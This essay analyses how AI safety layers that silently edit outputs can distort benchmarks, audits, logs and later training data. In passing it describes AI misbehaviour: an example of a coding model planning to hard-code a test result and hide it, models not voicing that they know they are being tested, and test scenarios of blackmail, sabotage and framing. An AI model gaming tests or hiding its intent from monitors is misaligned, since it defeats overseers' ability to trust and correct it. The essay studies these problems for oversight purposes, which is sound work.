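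With a hidden limit, testers see only the overall score. If the unrestricted model solves a share *s* of the tasks, and the limit affects a share *q* of them and lowers the success rate on those to *r*, the score is

(1 − *q*)*s* + *qr*.

Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of AI engineering tasks, but a hidden limit cuts its success rate to 40% on half of them. Testers would measure 60% overall. If the previous model had also scored 60%, they would report no progress. If the provider later narrowed the limit to a tenth of the tasks, the score would rise to 76%, and testers would report a large improvement in a model that hadn't changed.

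Fable 5's original hidden limit on frontier AI development would mainly have distorted the benchmarks outsiders use to judge how close AI systems are to doing AI research themselves.

### A summary of a model's reasoning is an edit

Overseers value a model's written reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, because it may reveal an intention that doesn't appear in the model's answer. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and block a suspicious action or send it to a person for review.

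Several leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, normally show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. The reasoning is the raw output and the summary is the delivered output, so summarising is a form of editing. Companies disclose that they do it, but a customer can't tell what a particular summary left out.

Suppose a coding model writes: "The function still fails the test. I'll make it return the expected number and not mention it." A summary might read: "Changing the function so that it passes the test." That describes the action correctly but leaves out the plan to hide it. This can happen even when the summarizing software works properly, because a good summary keeps the main steps of a long piece of reasoning, and the sentence that matters to an overseer may be a brief aside.

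Besides the commercial motive of preventing distillation, AI companies have a safety reason to hide raw reasoning from customers. If customers read the raw reasoning, the company has a reason to train the model to make it look acceptable, and the model might learn to leave out bad intentions while still acting on them. This supports giving customers a summary, but it doesn't justify withholding the original from overseers.

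Some evaluators do get the original. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning and to both the final version and a "railfree" one. In November, six people from Apollo started a four-month project inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas they will study, including whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting the company's controls.

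Raw reasoning isn't a complete account of what a model is doing, either. According to the Fable 5 card, Mythos 5's reasoning is denser and contains more jargon than that of earlier models, and the model doesn't always verbalise its awareness that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. A summary may be easier to read than dense reasoning, but its readers depend on the summariser having understood the original.

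### What DeepSeek's reasoning reveals about its answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model with the reasoning visible, so outsiders could compare it with the answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) made this comparison for 646 politically sensitive prompts and found that sensitive material in the reasoning was often missing from the answer or reworded. The omitted material included references to government accountability and to citizens organising themselves.

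This comparison shows that the answer left out something in the reasoning, but not why. An outside filter could have removed it, or the model could have learned during training to omit it. Because anyone can download R1, researchers can run it without DeepSeek's own filters. *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) studied refusals that persist in the downloaded model and so must come from the model itself.

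Auditors of a closed model can't separate the two causes in this way unless the provider lets them. If they have only a summary of the reasoning, they might not notice the loss, because the summariser could have dropped the same material.

### Companies can also edit what auditors publish

Outside evaluators who see the raw evidence may not be free to publish it. A redaction in a safety report is also an edit, and readers can judge the report much better if they know something was removed.

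Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a redacted version of an internal document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

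Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, so the public learned that the withheld examples pointed to weaker monitoring, though not what the examples were. The public report alone would have given readers no reason to adjust their view.

METR's other agreements gave readers different amounts of information about what was missing.

| METR publication | What the company could do | What readers were told |
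|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact its non-public information, or leave the project silently | About redactions only if METR thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Review and approve the post | That OpenAI had this right |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | That most of the best evidence was missing, with a table describing it |

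The third publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is by METR's account the most heavily redacted of the three, but it is also the most open about its redactions. In the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, companies removed some supporting details without any note in the text. METR also acknowledges that its choice of which redactions to challenge depended partly on its need for good relations with the companies.

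A quiet period after release can also mislead evaluators. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are evidence about the model and its safeguards together. But if a safety layer was stopping some of the model's harmful actions, they are weaker evidence about the model alone, for the same reason that the log in the earlier calculation stayed at 0.2%.

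### European law requires logs but not raw outputs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include AI used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, require something different.

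These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moves the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The Act gives a minimum list of log entries only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require logs to contain the raw output, the delivered output, or the classifier version. A company could argue that logging the delivered answers is enough. A regulator could reply that such a log can't help identify risks if the safety layer has already removed the evidence of them.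 The wording of Article 12 supports the regulator's reading but doesn't settle the matter.

An ordinary assistant that answers a question about paracetamol would usually fall outside these rules. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents. That duty doesn't require them to record every intervention, and an error that a safety layer silently corrects would rarely lead to an incident.

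### Raw logs hold private and dangerous text

The main objection to keeping raw outputs is that a safety layer often removes text for good reason. If it masks a phone number but the operator stores the original, someone can still steal the number. A log of blocked answers about weapons is worse, because it collects the model's most dangerous answers in one place. Operators can reduce these risks by restricting access, deleting old records and using hashes, but none of these measures fully solves the problem.

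Under *restricted access*, only a few approved people can read the raw text, and the system logs each time they do. This reduces leaks but doesn't make the readers independent of the operator. If the operator chooses who reads the records and what they may publish, the public depends on agreements like those METR has had to negotiate. Approved readers can also misuse what they see.

Retention limits reduce the amount of text that a thief could steal, but they also destroy evidence of problems that take a long time to notice. In August, Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident, which had happened in January. If the company had deleted those transcripts after six months, the minimum period in the AI Act, the evidence would have been gone. An operator could keep flagged outputs longer than others, but flagging might miss some that matter. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident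 because it had not identified those transcripts as ones with internet access.

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the text. An operator can give an auditor the hash of each record on the day it makes the record and keep the text private. If a dispute arises later, the operator produces the text, and the auditor calculates its hash and checks that it matches the one received earlier.

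Operators can also link the hashes so that a missing record is obvious. If *R*ₙ is the latest record and *H*ₙ₋₁ is the hash before it, the operator calculates

*H*ₙ = hash(*R*ₙ, *H*ₙ₋₁).

If each log record includes a hash of the previous record, changing or removing an old record changes every later hash. The auditor needs to keep a copy of a recent hash, because otherwise the operator could recalculate the whole chain without being detected.

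Hashes don't hide short, predictable text. A British mobile number has nine digits after the initial 07, so a computer that tries ten million numbers a second would get through all billion possibilities in under two minutes. Adding a long random string to each record before hashing it prevents this, as long as the string stays secret. Hashes also can't replace the text, because once the operator deletes a raw output, an auditor can use its hash to confirm a surviving copy but not to find out that the model wrote 12.

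None of these measures reveals an intervention that the operator never recorded. An auditor can test for missing records by using ordinary accounts to send requests that should trigger the layer, then asking for the log. If the operator left out 5% of interventions at random, there is a 0.6% chance that all of 100 test interventions would appear in the log. But if it left out one kind of intervention, such as hidden limits on a subject the auditor didn't think to test, all 100 could appear and the log would still be incomplete.

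## Do edited transcripts contaminate later training data?

Developers also use old transcripts to train new models. If a safety layer silently changed an answer, a developer may train on the changed text as though the model had written it. No published study appears to have shown silent safety edits contaminating a deployed assistant. Experiments from 2026 show that hidden changes to one model's outputs can affect another model that learns from them, but none tested ordinary safety edits.

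### How answers get back into training

Answers delivered to users can end up in later training data through providers' logs, users' ratings, published conversations, other text on the web, and outputs that developers use to train other models.

The first two routes depend on the provider's terms. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic had required users to opt in, but Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that it switched to an opt-out model in September 2025.

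| Personal accounts | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | May train models unless the user opts out | May train models unless the user opts out |
| Chats that the user rates | The whole conversation may train models, even after an opt-out | The company keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Chats flagged for safety | Staff may read them to investigate abuse | May train safety models, even after an opt-out |

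Flagged conversations matter most here because a safety layer is most likely to have altered them. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the company to use them to train models for its Safeguards team. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for the text of a flagged chat and seven years for its classifier scores. Anthropic could therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the text needed to check it. OpenAI's data-use pages don't specify whether it trains on flagged chats. Neither company's pages specify whether the "outputs" or "responses" it keeps are the model's original text or the version the user received.

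That detail also affects ratings. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to the paracetamol answer after the layer has silently changed 12 tablets to 8. If the provider stores only the raw output, it will attach the praise to the wrong dose, and training could reward the model for writing 12. In the same way, if a layer blocks a good answer and the user gives the refusal a thumbs-down, training could punish the good answer. Staff reviews carry a similar risk. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reports that Google warns Gemini users that people review some saved chats to improve its AI.

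The other routes can carry one company's edits into another company's model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web pages, data from partners and model-generated text among the company's sources. OpenAI filters out material such as hate speech and spam, but an answer that a safety layer has made vague would pass those filters. Developers now commonly use models' outputs in the later stages of training too. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, they use other language models to write prompts, produce answers, label preferences and check results.

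### Grok cites OpenAI's policy

The Hindu reported that in December 2023 an X user posted a screenshot of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, declining to answer and citing OpenAI's use case policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had accidentally collected some while training Grok. He called the problem "very rare", but the Daily Dot reported that many people doubted his explanation.

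Nobody outside xAI could test that account, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT or a safety layer wrote the original refusals. But the case is a plausible early example of refusal text spreading between chatbots. People noticed it because Grok named the wrong company. A silent edit contains no such clue, so a model could learn the same vagueness or omission without anyone recognising the source.

Visible notices can contaminate training data as well. If a stored answer includes the sentence "A safety check withheld this answer", a model trained on it may learn to write that sentence when no check has run. Users would then blame the layer for the model's own refusal, and an auditor who searched transcripts for the phrase would count too many interventions. Masking could have a similar effect by teaching a model to write {EMAIL} where an email address belongs. Operators can avoid this by storing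 notices in a separate field and excluding that field from training.

Some developers want models to learn refusals. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes how researchers turned harmful web texts into RefuseWeb, a dataset of conversations in which an assistant declines and responds constructively. Unlike the refusal Grok apparently learned, which belonged to another company's product, these were written for a model to learn.

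### Deliberate rewriting can make a model better

Training on revised answers is an established safety method. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it against written principles and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised answers. They know the text has changed, and they chose the principles behind the changes.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how much a similar revision step helps. They had Claude write answers to users facing ethical dilemmas, then rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. They tested models trained on these answers in fictional situations where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests before the extra training. Training on the answers without the final rewrite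 lowered the rate to 19%, while training on the rewritten answers lowered it to about 1%.

The rewrites worked well partly because they improved the whole answer and explained the reasons behind it. Safety layers usually have a narrower purpose. LLaDA-Guard, for example, turned a request about ending the world into one about understanding the universe, and a model trained on such rewrites could learn to change the subject.

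What a model learns from an unlabelled edit depends on what the edit changed. Training on the corrected paracetamol answer would probably help, because 8 tablets is the right limit. If the layer had deleted the limit, the model might learn to give doses without one. If the layer had removed detail from a harmless answer by mistake, the model might learn to be vague about a subject it could safely explain. A developer with only the delivered text can't easily tell the useful edits from the damaging ones.

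In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions encouraging ethical behaviour while Claude wrote its answers, then removed them from the training data. A model trained on this data learned to behave as though the instructions were still there. The best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, compared with 15% from training on acceptable answers written without extra instructions.

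Hidden prompt modification, one of Anthropic's three methods for limiting Fable 5, would leave the same kind of record if the operator kept only the user's request and the answer. The record would omit the instruction that made the answer unhelpful. A model trained on enough of these records might give weak answers without being told to. There is no evidence that this happened to a Claude model.

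Better test results after such training can also mislead. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on good responses to scenarios they had generated to resemble their tests. Enough of this data cut misbehaviour on the tests to about 1%, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. They warn that this makes problems harder to detect without making the model much safer. Claude did as well on the tests after training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice on other people's dilemmas as it did after 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better in the audits.

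Silent edits could create the first kind of data by accident, because they occur mostly on requests that a classifier recognises. A model trained on the edited transcripts might trigger that classifier less often but remain just as dangerous on requests the classifier misses.

### A filter that works well can ruin its own training data

Suppose a provider is retraining a classifier that predicts from a request whether the model will answer it harmfully. The logs contain 10,000 requests of one kind, all of which drew harmful raw outputs. The safety layer rewrote 9,000 of the answers, which the logs record as safe. It missed the other 1,000, which reviewers later labelled harmful.

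A classifier trained on this log learns that such requests carry a 10% risk, when the true figure is 100%. If the layer had caught 9,900 of the answers, the classifier would learn a risk of 1%, so the better the layer works, the more misleading its log becomes. If nobody had found the missed answers, the classifier would learn that the requests carry no risk.

If the provider blocks any request with a predicted risk above 50%, the retrained classifier will let all 10,000 through. Users are still mostly protected as long as the layer keeps rewriting answers. But a provider that sees a predicted risk of 10% might decide that the answers to these requests no longer need rewriting. All the harmful answers would then reach users, and once reviewers had labelled them, the next retraining would push the predicted risk back up to 100%. The provider could keep alternating between too little protection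 and a corrected classifier, with users receiving harmful answers each time.

A classifier that reads answers instead of requests would have a different problem. The 9,000 rewritten answers are safe, so their labels are correct, but the log no longer contains the harmful originals that the old classifier caught. The only harmful answers left are the 1,000 it missed. A new version trained on this log might get better at unusual cases and worse at obvious ones.

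The log also makes the old classifier's 9,000 correct interventions look like false alarms when they are compared with the stored answers. This gives the provider a reason to make the classifier less sensitive.

Content moderation systems already retrain on data collected during use. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes platforms continually refining their classifiers with feedback and new data, and notes that relabelling old data after a rule change is often impractical. An error in the stored labels could therefore persist through several versions of a classifier.

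### Hospital models have the same problem

The closest measurements of this loop come from hospital prediction models. They are only an analogy for AI assistants, but the mechanism is similar. A model warns that a patient may die, doctors treat the patient, and the patient survives. A new model trained on that record may underestimate how dangerous the patient's symptoms were.

In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this with data from 130,000 critical care admissions, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023). ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom the model does not flag.

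| Situation | Effect | Equivalent in a safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital retrains a model that predicts deaths after using it | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity | Retraining a classifier on its own edited logs |
| It builds that model after using one that predicts kidney injury | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity | Training a second classifier on logs that the first has changed |
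| It uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% | Running two layers that alter each other's evidence |

The researchers found no method that worked in every case for updating the models. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes such models as potential "victims of their own success".

Real health services have to consider the same risk. Scotland uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that when researchers developed the fourth version, family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might act on them.

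A model's measured accuracy can fall because the model is useful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* points out that a model may separate high-risk from low-risk patients less well after deployment because doctors have helped the people it flagged. It also describes how a model can stay accurate while its predictions lead to harmful treatment. A safety-layer operator therefore can't use accuracy on delivered outputs to decide whether a classifier is working.

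These feedback effects can be small. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) simulated a social network where moderation changed what people posted, and therefore what the moderation classifier had to judge. The share of dangerous content rose from 20% to about 22%.

AI providers also have an advantage over hospitals. Once doctors treat a patient, nobody can observe what would have happened without treatment. But when a safety layer edits an answer, the raw output already exists, so the provider can save it for training and still protect the user. A hidden limit like Fable 5's removes this advantage because it leaves no unrestricted answer to save.

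### More accurate answers can be worse to learn from

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, tested how hidden rewriting affects a model trained on the rewritten text. They wanted to stop competitors from copying a model, so they had a second model rewrite its step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The rewritten solutions had to stay coherent and keep correct answers, but make poor training data.

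The researchers tried different instructions for the rewriter and kept those that most reduced the accuracy of small "student" models. Training on the rewritten solutions instead of the originals reduced students' accuracy by as much as 61.3% and left it below 20% on two sets of test problems, with stronger students losing more.

Meanwhile, the answers a user would receive became more accurate, by about 3% on one set of problems and 22% on another, because the rewriter corrected some of the original model's mistakes. A provider that checked only whether its edits improved users' answers would have missed the damage to training. Rewording the solutions before training made the students even worse.

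These rewrites were designed to harm training, unlike safety edits. The experiment shows that edits can read well and still greatly reduce the value of training data, but it doesn't measure how much damage ordinary safety edits cause. Safety edits would also affect a much smaller share of the data.

### A model can learn from another model's steering

Steering vectors, another method Anthropic has named for Fable 5, can affect later models even through text that seems unrelated to the change. This is a form of *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up another's trait from data that doesn't mention it. In the usual demonstration, researchers tell a model that it loves owls and have it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers then names the owl as its favourite animal more often.

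Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that in subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs largely learns a steering vector. When they added a vector to a model's activations and trained another copy on its outputs, the copy's activations shifted in a similar direction, even if the vector was random. When the vector represented a trait, such as concise writing or talking like a pirate, a stronger effect on the first model tended to make the trait appear more in the copy.

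The effect usually occurs only when both models share the same starting point, so a provider training a new version of its own model would face a greater risk than a competitor. Blank and colleagues found the effect weaker and less consistent when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. But in *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) transferred biases in four models using data containing only numbers, and the effect persisted when they trained all the weights.

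A hidden limit that used steering could therefore leave a trace in logs, and training on those logs might pass some of the weakness to the next model. But Morgulis and Hewitt trained on 10,000 examples, all from a steered model, while Anthropic expected its hidden limit to affect 0.03% of traffic, or about three conversations in 10,000. Neither paper shows that such a small share would have any effect.

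Screening edited transcripts for harmful content wouldn't necessarily help. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Researchers could test for contamination directly by running a normal safety layer on one large set of conversations, then training one copy of a model on the raw outputs, a second on the silently edited outputs, and a third on the edited outputs with labels. Testing all three without the layer would show what the edits had taught them. They should vary the share of edited outputs from a realistic fraction of 1% up to 100% to see how much editing it takes to cause a problem.

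### OpenAI's goblins

The closest case in a deployed assistant involved a verbal habit, not a safety edit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025.

When OpenAI trained its models to support an optional "Nerdy" personality, it unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers written without the personality. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which models produced the word, developers reused their outputs as training data, and later models became more likely to produce it.

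OpenAI didn't measure how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much from the original rewards. But the case shows that a quirk can pass from one part of a product to another and into later models without anyone intending it. It also shows that repair can be slow. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to tell the model in its Codex instructions to avoid mentioning goblins.

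OpenAI could find the goblins in its training data by filtering for the names of creatures, although it had to allow for legitimate uses of "frog". If a safety layer makes answers slightly vaguer, there is no single word to filter for, so a developer would need a record of which answers the layer changed.

### Four ways to protect the data

Developers can label altered answers, exclude them, keep both versions, or have people review a sample of raw outputs before the layer acts. A classifier trained on the data will give very different results depending on the method. Suppose 5,000 of the raw outputs to 10,000 requests are harmful, a true risk of 50%, and the layer rewrites 4,500 of those and no harmless ones.

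| What the classifier learns from | Risk it learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered outputs with no labels | 5% | Rewritten answers look like the model's own |
| Delivered outputs, excluding altered ones | 9% | Most of the harmful cases are missing |
| Labelled outputs, counting every altered one as harmful | 50% | False positives would count as harm |
| Both versions, with reviewed labels | 50% | The provider has to store harmful text |
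| A random sample of 400 raw outputs, reviewed by people | Usually 45% to 55% | Rare harms may not appear |

*Excluding altered answers* seems safe but hardly improves this classifier. It leaves 500 harmful answers among 5,500. If *m* is the true share of harmful outputs and *d* is the share of those that the layer alters, the classifier learns

*m*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *md*).

Excluding edited transcripts gives the right answer in the earlier example only because every raw output there was harmful. Exclusion is more useful when a developer is training a language model to imitate past answers, because the model can't copy edits that aren't in its training data. But it leaves fewer examples on sensitive subjects, where good answers are hardest to write.

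*Provenance labels* record whether the main model, a fallback model or the safety layer wrote each part of an answer. They are easy to add, and they let developers choose different data for different purposes. Without them, a developer might train Fable on answers that Opus wrote after a fallback, teaching the stronger model to imitate the weaker one on the subjects that trigger the classifiers. But a label kept in a log doesn't go with the answer when a user copies it to a web page.

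A hidden signature in the text can last longer. Ma and colleagues put one in 10% of their rewritten solutions and could usually detect it in the models trained on them, with almost no false alarms. Such a signature would help a provider show that another company had trained on its outputs, but it is one more undisclosed change to the text.

Developers may also be able to look for unlabelled steering in the data itself. Morgulis and Hewitt trained a new vector on their number lists, and it closely matched the original. When they added it to a model, the model's answers revealed the hidden bias. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that such data can be used to tell whether a bias came from a prompt or a steering vector and, for a vector, which layer of the model it changed. Both papers used data made entirely by biased models, so a few steered answers in a normal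 log would be much harder to find.

*Training on both versions* gives a model the most information. The developer can present the raw output as the worse answer and the revision as the better one, so the model learns the difference between 12 tablets and 8. But this works only if the revision is better, so people would have to check the pairs first. In the first example of a classifier's false positives, only 90 of 1,089 interventions involved harmful answers. If a provider turned all 1,089 into training pairs, 92% of them could teach the model to avoid harmless answers or make them vague.

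*Reviewing a random sample before intervention* shows developers and auditors how the raw model behaves. The user can still receive the edited answer or a refusal, so the review doesn't expose anyone else to harm.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a similar check in content moderation. Twenty senior moderators labelled examples over five rounds to build a library of past cases for an automated moderator. Other moderators independently reviewed a random 10% of the labels in each round, and a batch entered the library only if agreement exceeded 95%. Moderators also review samples of later cases from the system's logs and hold back a batch for correction if too many labels are wrong. A safety-layer operator could use the same procedure, but the reviewers would need to see the raw outputs. If they saw only the 9,000 rewritten answers in the classifier example, they could agree on every one and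 still approve a dataset that made the requests look safe.
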